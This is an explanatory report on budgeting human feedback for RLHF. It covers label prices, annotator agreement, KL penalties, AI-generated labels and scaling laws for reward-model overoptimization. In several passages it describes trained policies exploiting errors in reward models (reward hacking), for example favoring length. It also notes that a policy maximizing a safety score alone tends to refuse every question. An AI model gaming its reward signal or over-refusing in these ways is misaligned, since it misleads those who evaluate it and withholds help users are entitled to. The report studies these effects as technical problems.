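# Budgeting human feedback: when to buy fresh labels and when to rely on regularization, AI feedback or old data

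## Human feedback as a scarce input, and the ways of using less of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which produces one comparison, or label. A laboratory gathers thousands of these labels and adjusts the model to give more responses like the ones people picked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Other stages teach the model to follow instructions, or reward it on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF deals with qualities that no program can check, such as style and preferences people find hard to put into words.

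Assessing those qualities requires human judges, who are the scarce input. Large, high-quality sets of comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. The comparisons also become outdated as training changes the model, because people judged the responses it gave earlier. A laboratory that wants a better model can pay for new judgments or find a way to need fewer.

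### From comparisons to a trained model

The process has three steps. The laboratory first trains a model that can follow a user's request. It then collects comparisons and uses them to fit a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human. Finally, it trains the language model to produce responses that score well. In this literature the language model is called a "policy", meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The model from the first step usually serves as the reference policy, the trusted starting point.

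To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons. This formula depends only on score differences, so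 the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a given prompt.

The third step could simply maximize the score. This tends to go wrong. A policy that maximizes a "safety" score alone tends to refuse every question, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, and errors in the reward model make things worse, because the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. Laboratories therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

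maximize: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

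The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to the reference policy's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one of them scores a point higher. The best policy favors the higher-scoring response by 2.7 to 1 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the trained policy and the reference policy. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss eliminates the reward term, so the laboratory can train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

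Methods also differ in when they collect labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several schedules. In offline training, the lab collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, fits the reward model, and then optimizes the policy. In periodic training, it repeats this in rounds, collecting labels on the latest policy's responses and retraining on all the labels gathered so far. In online training, it updates the reward model and the policy slightly after each small batch of labels (64 prompts in the paper's experiments).

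The word "online" can mislead here, because offline RLHF also generates new responses during the third step, but the reward model scores them and no person sees them. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with DPO. DPO learns from real human judgments of the responses in its dataset, while RLHF with a fixed reward model learns from the current policy's responses, using only an estimate of what people would think of them. To get human judgment of the current model's responses, a laboratory has to buy a fresh label, which is a new human comparison of those responses.

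### From weekly labels to fixed datasets

Some developers of early large systems routinely bought fresh labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected crowdworkers' feedback on its newest models and updated its reward models and policies about once a week. The team had noticed that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. It also trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models, while the second's came one-third from early models and the rest from improved ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

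Meta worked the same way on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open models, describes collecting about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls such repeated rounds effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

DPO made it easier to do without new human labels. Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of generating responses and gathering new judgments, and many such datasets soon became available. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists human datasets such as WebGPT's 20,000 comparisons alongside much larger ones judged by a language model, including one of about a million comparisons. Developers turned to these alternatives in large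 part because human judgment is expensive, but they did not stop collecting it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new human comparisons in each of six rounds.

### An invented laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory has 200,000 old comparisons, all of them on responses from an earlier version of its model, and $260,000 to spend on feedback. The number of old comparisons matches the size of the offline dataset in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues. The budget would buy another 200,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each, a price that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate from reported crowdworker costs in *Human or Synthetic?*. That price covers only annotators' pay and is at the low end of their range, so a usable label may well cost more.

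At that price, doubling its stock of human labels would use the laboratory's whole budget. The same paper estimates that an AI-made comparison costs between one and two cents, including the cost of generating the responses, so $260,000 would buy 13 to 25 million of them. The laboratory could also spend nothing and train more cautiously on the labels it already has.

### Four options for the next dollar

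Fresh labels are expensive, but using them can reduce the total number of labels needed. Asghari and colleagues matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000 labels collected online. If that ratio carried over to the invented laboratory, $26,000 of fresh labels would be as useful as its entire old stock. It may not carry over, because the experiment used a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human choices. The winning method also selected the comparisons it could learn most from, so freshness does not account for the whole gain.

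Fresh labels take time to collect, and they too go stale as the model improves. They may also become harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time on pairs from early models, but only 67% on pairs from RLHF-trained ones. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. RLHF also narrows the range of responses a model gives, which the team tried to offset by showing crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

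Training more conservatively requires no new labels. A training rule is conservative if it gives up possible improvements in the model to avoid acting on poorly supported reward estimates. The most common way to do this is to raise β. Another is pessimism, which optimizes a lower bound on the reward instead of the best estimate. Xiong and colleagues prove that pessimism is an efficient way to learn from a fixed dataset.

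A less obvious danger is that raising β may not prevent overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher score means a better response. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it, and they propose a stronger penalty in its place. A laboratory that relies on raising β alone could end up with a model that is both overly constrained and overoptimized.

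AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, eliminates nearly all of the cost of a label. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that for general helpfulness, a human label costs about 130 times as much as an AI label. They trained three small open models on human or AI data at matched budgets, and AI data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both. But most of the gain from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the performance curves flattened and one fell. With $13,000 of human labels, two of the three models passed the AI-data peak on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. The researchers suspect that the gains from AI data levelled off because they used a single generator and a single judge. If so, more labels from the same judge repeat the same mistakes, and 25 million of them would be worth little more to the invented laboratory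 than the first hundred thousand. An AI judge also graded these results, though it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

Labels already collected can also be reused for free, but a reward model fitted to old responses may misjudge new ones. *Llama 2* warns that reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly without comparisons from the latest model. Yet the same team kept public datasets of other models' responses in its training mix, because it saw no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time but used only the latest batches for DPO. This seems sensible, because a reward model can learn something general about quality from any model's responses, whereas DPO directly raises and lowers the probability of the particular responses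 in the data, and an old response may be one that the current model would hardly ever give.

### Substitutes and complements

A laboratory can trade labels against regularization, at a rate that follows from the formula for the best policy. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model wrongly scores one of them half a point higher. The trained policy favors the overrated response by 2.7 to 1 if the penalty weight β is 0.5, and by 148 to 1 if β is 0.1. If more labels cut the error to a tenth of a point, the laboratory can use β = 0.1 and the ratio is again 2.7 to 1. The ratio depends on the error divided by β, so a more accurate reward model makes a weaker penalty safe.

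If errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, as sampling error ordinarily does, doubling the labels from 200,000 to 400,000 cuts errors by about 29% and lets β fall by the same share. That is a modest return on $260,000. The return is higher if the new labels fall where the reward model is most wrong, which is likely to be on responses that the old labels cover poorly. This is a large part of the case for buying fresh labels instead of more labels of the old kind.

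Early practice might seem to confirm that fresh labels can replace the penalty altogether. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001, and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The policy's divergence typically stayed below 100, so the charge came to less than a tenth of a point, about the gap between two responses that people would choose 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. But the team's runs on fixed data used the same setting, so weekly labels cannot take the credit for it. Meta, with weekly labels of its own, kept coefficients of 0.01 and 0.005 because they made training more stable and reduced the exploitation of the reward model. (The coefficients are not comparable between the two, since the rewards are on different scales.)

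Newer online methods have kept a penalty too, which suggests that labels and regularization are also complements. Asghari and colleagues pull the policy toward a running average of its own recent parameters instead of the starting model, so it can move far in total but not in any one step. Even with this constraint and a steady supply of labels, performance collapsed after some number of batches until they added a small positive constant to the training signal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that loosening the penalty from one round to the next beat a fixed penalty, but moving the reference policy forward did better still.

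It is less clear whether mixing human and AI labels combines the accuracy of one with the volume of the other. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human labels, and the mixture almost never beat the better of the two sources alone. They pooled both kinds of label in a single training run. A laboratory could instead use its human labels to check the AI judge, which their experiment did not test.

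## What a usable human label costs

Choosing between human labels and their substitutes depends on the price of a human label, and published figures range from eight cents to about $100. Much of this range comes from differences in the work, since tagging a short comment takes seconds, comparing two long answers takes minutes, and preparing an expert task can take far longer. The figures also differ because some include only the annotator's pay, while others add a vendor's share or the cost of checking.

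### Time and pay

The largest part of a label's cost is usually the annotator's time multiplied by an hourly wage. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, paid annotators £9 an hour to label 5,000 comments. The work took 26 hours, or about 19 seconds a comment. Including the recruitment platform's fee, the labels cost $416, or 8.3 cents each.

Comparing long answers is much slower. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed annotators who read a demanding question, a source document and two long answers before choosing the better answer. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, which costs about $1.75 at $15 an hour.

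Wages vary too. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports average pay of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour for its contracted crowdworkers, at least double the local average. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk by the task, which came to at least $15 an hour, and paid $20 an hour on the freelancing site Upwork. At these wages, the seven-minute comparison costs $0.82 to $2.33. Paying by the task can also change how people work. Bai and colleagues drew about half of their regular workers from Mechanical Turk, but those workers supplied 80% to 85% of the weekly comparisons, partly because task rates rewarded quicker conversations.

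The $1.30 price used so far comes from Ganguli and colleagues' project, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies. To estimate what it would cost to commission similar data today, Banerjee and colleagues divided the project's reported labor cost of at least $60,000 by the number of samples, about 39,000 in the paper or 45,000 in the public release. They got $1.30 to $1.55 a sample. The original pay rates are consistent with this estimate, since workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 for each.

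But each sample in that calculation is a whole conversation, and workers chose between two replies after every turn. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, so a single comparison cost between 40 cents and $1.90. Assuming an average of 2.5 turns, $1.30 a conversation works out to 52 cents a comparison. That price also covers the time workers spent writing their side of the conversation.

Banerjee and colleagues checked their conclusions at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per human sample, but not at 52 cents. Their main result would probably hold at that price too, because the 10,000 human samples they priced at $13,000 would cost $5,200, still more than five times their largest budget for AI-made data.

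A laboratory can also get more from each hour of annotation it pays for. When CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose an answer and also mark the passages they liked and disliked, with reasons, the average time rose only from 419 to 455 seconds, which suggests that most of the effort goes into reading and forming a judgment. The researchers then had the model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, which turned each pair of answers into about ten training pairs. In human evaluations, the model trained on these rewrites scored 169 Elo points above one trained on ordinary comparisons, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. The evidence is thin, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points and a single model of 8 billion parameters, but a gain anywhere near that size would easily justify 9% more annotation time.

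### What the vendor keeps

A laboratory that hires annotators through a vendor also pays for the vendor's services. One such vendor, Mercor, recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

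Gross revenue is everything customers paid, including the money passed on to the contractors who do the work. A Chinese summary of the same documents, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds. At that share, contractors received roughly $410 million in the half-year, and Mercor kept about $205 million for its other costs and any profit.

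The summary also gives Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work. It was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. If contractor pay is the only direct cost, customers paid $1.37 for each dollar of pay in 2025 and $1.49 in mid-2026, and would pay $2.27 in 2030. At the same wage, the same work would then cost about 50% more than in mid-2026. Margins may not rise that far, though, because a forecast written for investors may be optimistic and large customers can switch to rivals.

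Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualized gross revenue was $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $2 billion in June. Annualized figures scale up a short recent period, so they cannot be added to the half-year total. At a one-third share, Mercor would keep about $1 billion of the $3 billion.

Self-service platforms charge less, but the laboratory has to train and supervise the annotators itself. In the TikTok study, the platform's fee was £77.92 on £234 of wages, or a third of pay, compared with roughly half at Mercor.

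### Checks, discards and delay

Some of the labels a laboratory pays for will be wrong or unusable. For *MRMR* (2025), a test set for document-retrieval systems, annotators spent 10 minutes on each question and a second person spent 4 minutes validating the result. At the base rate of $7 an hour, validation raised the labor cost per question by 40%, from $1.17 to $1.63.

Developers who want near-certain labels pay for many votes on each pair. *HPSv3* (2025), which trains a model to predict which of two images people prefer, accepted only annotators who judged at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly. It collected 9 to 19 votes on each pair and trained only on pairs where confidence in the majority's choice exceeded 95%. If each vote cost 8.3 cents, the same as a label on a TikTok comment, one pair would cost $0.75 to $1.58, not counting the money spent on discarded pairs.

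Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that text comparisons cost $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, and annotators discarded pairs they could not decide on. Fewer than 20 people did the work, at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months.

That rate produces 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. Elsewhere the paper reports that "fewer than 500K" pairs passed full human verification, which fits only if 500,000 is a very loose upper limit. Reaching 500,000 in nine months would have taken nearly 13,000 pairs a week. The price also leaves out the work of some researchers who labelled pairs without pay. And the annotators were checking pairs from public datasets, often with search engines and AI assistants, so the price is not quite the cost of comparing a new model's responses.

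Training on low-cost human data can be worse than not training at all. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit comment scores instead of hiring annotators. All three performed worse than their untrained baselines. Filtering the data by topic and score did not solve the problem, which suggests that the preferences themselves were at fault.

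We can use these components to estimate roughly what two kinds of comparison cost. The calculation below uses pay of 52 cents for a turn in a short chat and $1.75 for a pair of long answers. It takes the checking time from *MRMR* and the vendor's one-third share from Mercor, and assumes that a tenth of the pairs are unusable.

| Running price per comparison | Short chat turn | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
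| Annotator's pay | $0.52 | $1.75 |
| With a second person's check (+40%) | $0.73 | $2.44 |
| With the vendor's share (one third of the bill) | $1.09 | $3.67 |
| After discarding 10% of pairs | $1.21 | $4.07 |

With the extra costs included, the total is more than twice the price of the labor. For short chats, this increase roughly offsets the error of counting a conversation as one comparison, so $1.30 remains a reasonable working price, though partly by luck. For long answers, $1.30 is far too low. The invented laboratory's $260,000 would buy about 215,000 checked comparisons of short chats but only 64,000 of long answers. The borrowed numbers come from other kinds of work, so a real quote could easily differ by a factor of two.

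The price of labels doesn't account for the delay in collecting them. A short comparison that pays 52 cents takes about two minutes at $15 an hour, so 200,000 of them take nearly 7,000 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for 30 people. At the pace Liu and colleagues report, the same order would take between 67 and 100 weeks. If the laboratory updates its model every week during that time, only the last week's labels will be fresh when the order is complete.

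### Expert work and the comparison with computing costs

Much of the money now goes to work more elaborate than picking the better of two answers. In China, industry insiders quoted by 硅星人 in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) said an item that includes a record of a user's behavior costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or roughly $150 to $440. A complete record of a work task can fetch about 10,000 yuan, close to $1,500. Vendors base the price on what an expert would normally earn for similar work and how long the item takes, and may add the cost of writing scoring criteria, building software for the model to practice in, and finding errors. Some tasks have more than a hundred scoring criteria, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a simple comparison.

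The $100 figure for an expert item has a weaker basis. Zhu and Kang assume it in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* to compare data and computing costs for two models. For MiniMax-M1, which learned from about 140,000 samples, they estimate a data cost of $14 million, 28 times the $500,000 computing cost. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 annotations, 167 times the $360 computing cost.

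Both ratios rise and fall with the assumed price. Zhu and Kang correctly note that data would still cost more than computing if the price were a tenth of what they assumed. But MiniMax's developers did not report what their data cost, and the $14 million is what human labelling would have cost at $100 a sample. At $3.57 a sample, the data and the computing would have cost the same. The assumed price also matters to the invented laboratory, whose entire budget would buy 2,600 items at $100 each.

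Zhu and Kang estimate that, across the industry, data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They added up estimated revenues for major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the estimated computing cost of training top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B.

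The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes sales to all customers, even those that trained none of the listed models. The computing total, as Zhu and Kang state, covers only final training runs and omits earlier experiments. If developers spent more than $2.10 on other computing for every dollar spent on final runs, computing was the larger cost. Counting annotators employed directly by the laboratories would push the ratio the other way, because vendor revenue excludes their wages. The estimate makes it plausible that the industry spent more on labelling than on final training runs, but it does not establish that a typical laboratory spends more on labels than on computing.

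Their growth figure is harder to accept. They report that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. Weinberg reported in *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* that the company's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, so they must have been about $100 million in the first half of 2023. Eighty-eight times that amount is $8.8 billion, far more than the combined 2024 revenue of Scale (about $870 million) and Surge (about $1.2 billion).

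The factor of 88 therefore cannot describe the growth of the whole market. Zhu and Kang attribute it largely to Mercor, whose gross revenue was only $10 million in mid-2024, according to Hornstein's *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. A fourfold rise, like Scale's, is a better estimate of how much spending grew.

### Correcting the price for disagreement

People often disagree about which response is better, and a label that another person might well have reversed carries less information than one everyone would give. The rate at which two annotators agree gives an estimate of how much information is lost.

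Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each annotator picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Let c = 2q − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Substituting q = (1 + c)/2 gives A = (1 + c²)/2, and therefore

c² = 2A − 1

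This quantity is the share of an error-free label's information that each label carries. For example, a laboratory might measure how strongly people favor polite responses by recording +1 when an annotator picks the more polite response and −1 otherwise, then averaging over n comparisons. With error-free labels, the average settles near a value m, and if m is small, the standard error of the average is about 1/√n. Random mistakes shrink the average to c × m but leave the scatter almost unchanged. Dividing by c recovers m but raises the standard error to 1/(c√n), so restoring the original precision takes 1/c² times as many labels.

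Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% for the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected. That rate implies that annotators are right about 75% of the time and that each label carries 26% as much information as an error-free one. At $1.30 per label, the information in one error-free label costs $5.00.

The price of a usable label varies considerably with the agreement rate. CH-Wang and colleagues report agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If annotators choose each of the two options equally often, kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so it gives the share of information directly.

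| Annotators and task | Agreement | Information per label | Cost per noise-free equivalent at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarization | 60% | 0.20 | $6.50 |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | 63% | 0.26 | $5.00 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, long answers | about 73% (kappa 0.47) | 0.47 | $2.77 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | 80% | 0.60 | $2.17 |

A label on the long answers costs more than $1.30. At the $4.07 estimated above, the equivalent of one error-free label costs $8.66. Banerjee and colleagues' rates are also uncertain, because two of the researchers judged only 50 comparisons for each task. The 95% interval around 60% runs from about 46% to 74%, so a label might carry almost no information or nearly half as much as an error-free one. A laboratory can measure its own rate fairly cheaply by having a second person judge 1,400 pairs, which would cost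 about $1,800 at $1.30 each and estimate the information per label to within about 0.05.

The formula also describes a favorable case, in which m is small. If 88% of error-free choices went the same way, m would be larger, and a label from annotators with 63% agreement would carry only 0.13 of the information in an error-free label. Shared mistakes can also make the agreement rate overstate the quality of the labels. For example, annotators who are all swayed by a confident tone will agree on the wrong response.

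At 63% agreement, the invented laboratory's 200,000 old comparisons would be worth about 52,000 error-free ones. The value of a new batch with the same error rate would fall in the same proportion, so the correction cancels out when the laboratory compares old crowd labels with new ones. It matters when the laboratory chooses between annotators of different quality. Specialists who agree 80% of the time are worth up to 2.3 times the price of crowdworkers who agree 63% of the time. A check that adds 40% to the price pays for itself if it raises agreement from 63% to more than 68%.

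The same arithmetic suggests that a laboratory with plenty of prompts should usually collect one training label on each of many pairs, rather than several labels on each pair. When two annotators agree 63% of the time, the majority vote of three is right about 85% of the time and carries 49% as much information as an error-free label. Three single labels on different pairs carry 78% as much in total. Repeated votes make more sense for a test set, where each label has to be reliable on its own.

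### When disagreement is a matter of taste

People can disagree because they want different things, but the discussion so far treats a dissenting annotator as mistaken. Suppose that 75.5% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, 24.5% prefer the longer one, and nobody makes a mistake. Two people chosen at random will agree 63% of the time. They would agree just as often if one answer were better and each person had a 24.5% chance of error, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish differing preferences from mistakes.

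The cost of a usable label then depends on what the laboratory wants to learn. If it is training a single model to give the answer most people prefer, minority votes obscure the majority's choice just as mistakes do, and a usable label still costs $5.00. If it wants to know how opinion divides, every label is a valid observation and costs $1.30. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this second approach and trains reward models on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response. When people marked different passages, CH-Wang and colleagues likewise treated the differences as information about the breadth of human preferences.

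Some evidence suggests that plain error accounts for much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues had people re-label verified pairs without AI tools. Their choices matched the verified labels 81% of the time on objective questions, where taste should matter little, and 76% of the time on subjective ones. If the verified labels are correct and mistakes are independent, two people with 81% accuracy would agree only 69% of the time, even if their tastes were identical. With 76% accuracy, they would agree 64% of the time, which is close to the rate in Bai and colleagues' data. This evidence is only suggestive. Many of the objective questions involved code or specialist facts, which are easy to get wrong without tools, and comparisons of tone or length leave more room for taste.

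A laboratory could test whether its annotators disagree because of taste or guesswork by showing them the same pairs again a few weeks later. Those who were guessing will reverse their choices more often than those with settled tastes. Even if taste explains most of the disagreement, the labels may reflect the tastes of very few people. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers, and about 50 of them produced about 80% of the conversations.

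## How far a model can be trained on a fixed set of labels

Before paying for new labels, a laboratory should check whether it is making full use of the ones it has. If its KL penalty is too strong, training stops while the policy could still improve under the existing reward model, and loosening the penalty would produce a better model without new labels. Loosening it too far leads to overoptimization. The best setting changes as the laboratory adds labels.

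### The rise and fall of true quality

Finding the best setting means measuring true quality many times during training, which is expensive when people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

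They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model's favorite becomes the answer. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

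reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, but the first, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

For quality to fall, the reward model has to be systematically wrong about responses unlike the labelled ones. Random error would only slow the improvement. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance. Choosing responses with high scores then partly selects for noise, so quality rises by only half a point, on average, for each point of score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of systematic error. If longer answers are always better among the labelled responses, the reward model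 learns to favor length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They attribute most of b to errors of this kind.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the team added penalties of various strengths, a stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from its starting point. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to other training settings.

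Better reward models raised the curve. Under reinforcement learning, *b* fell steadily as the reward model grew, while *a* hardly changed. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

Above about 2,000 comparisons, extra labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, whereas training four times on the same labels did not improve them. But the team found no simple rule connecting a and b to the number of labels.

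### Why labels and a looser penalty go together

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. The best distance is therefore a/(2b), and the gain there is a²/(4b).

In an illustration with invented numbers, a = 1 and b = 0.1, so the best distance is 5 and the peak gain is 2.5. If the laboratory buys enough labels to halve b to 0.05, the peak gain doubles to 5, but the policy has to move to a distance of 10 to reach it. At a distance of 5, the gain is 5 × (1 − 0.05 × 5) = 3.75. The gain has then risen by 1.25, which is half of the 2.5 increase that the new labels make possible. That fraction is the same for any a and b, as long as the labels halve b.

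Loosening the penalty without buying the labels is worse. At a distance of 10 with b still at 0.1, the gain is 10 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the model is no better than before training. The laboratory has to buy the labels and loosen the penalty together. (The numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not realistic for best-of-n sampling, which would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach a distance of 5.)

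The same effect is stronger on the reinforcement-learning curve, which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. With a = 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the best distance from 2.7 to 20 and raises the peak gain from 1.4 to 5.0. A laboratory that halves b but stays at a distance of 2.7 raises its gain only to 2.0, less than a fifth of the possible increase. The exact size of this effect is unreliable, because a small error in a/b greatly changes the best distance.

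Both formulas also give the share of the peak gain that a laboratory keeps if it chooses the distance badly. If the policy is at u times the best distance, that share is u(2 − u) for best-of-n sampling and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance, relative to the best | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 85% |
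| 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 150% | 75% | 89% |
| 200% | 0% | 61% |

Small mistakes in either direction do little harm. Being too conservative does more harm when the laboratory still uses a penalty it chose for a much weaker reward model. The 25% row is the least reliable for reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues note that their formula probably fails close to the starting point.

### How fast the peak moves as labels accumulate

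Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the number of labels. Their theory treats the true quality of possible responses as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and gives no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which grows very slowly with m. If only a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the laboratory allows a KL divergence of K, then

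gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Keeping the divergence K well below log(pM) wastes some of the labels' value, while going well above it risks overoptimization. Each doubling of the number of labels raises the divergence worth allowing by log 2, or about 0.7. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so this increase corresponds to doubling n.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues labelled comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each small model, they recorded the peak gain over values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in peak gain, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. A line in log M fit almost as well as the one in √(log M). The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when random noise reversed about a third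 of the labels. Since it held from 600 comparisons upward, Gao and colleagues' minimum of 2,000 may be partly due to the weaker models of 2022.

If the invented laboratory went from 200,000 to 400,000 labels, it would gain only about a tenth as much quality as the increase from 600 to 300,000 adds, whether the true relationship is √(log M) or log M. Each doubling adds about the same amount and costs twice as much as the one before. However, this estimate applies to more labels of the old kind and not to fresh ones, because all the comparisons in the experiment came from the reference policy's responses and the theory assumes that the laboratory chooses pairs without knowing anything about their quality.

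Research on robot control also provides evidence that more data justifies more aggressive training. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons between short stretches of recorded movement. It weights each stretch by e^(A/λ), where A is the stretch's estimated quality and λ has the same role as β in the formula for the best language policy. With a small λ, the robot imitates only the few stretches with the highest estimated quality, and with a large λ it imitates nearly all of them.

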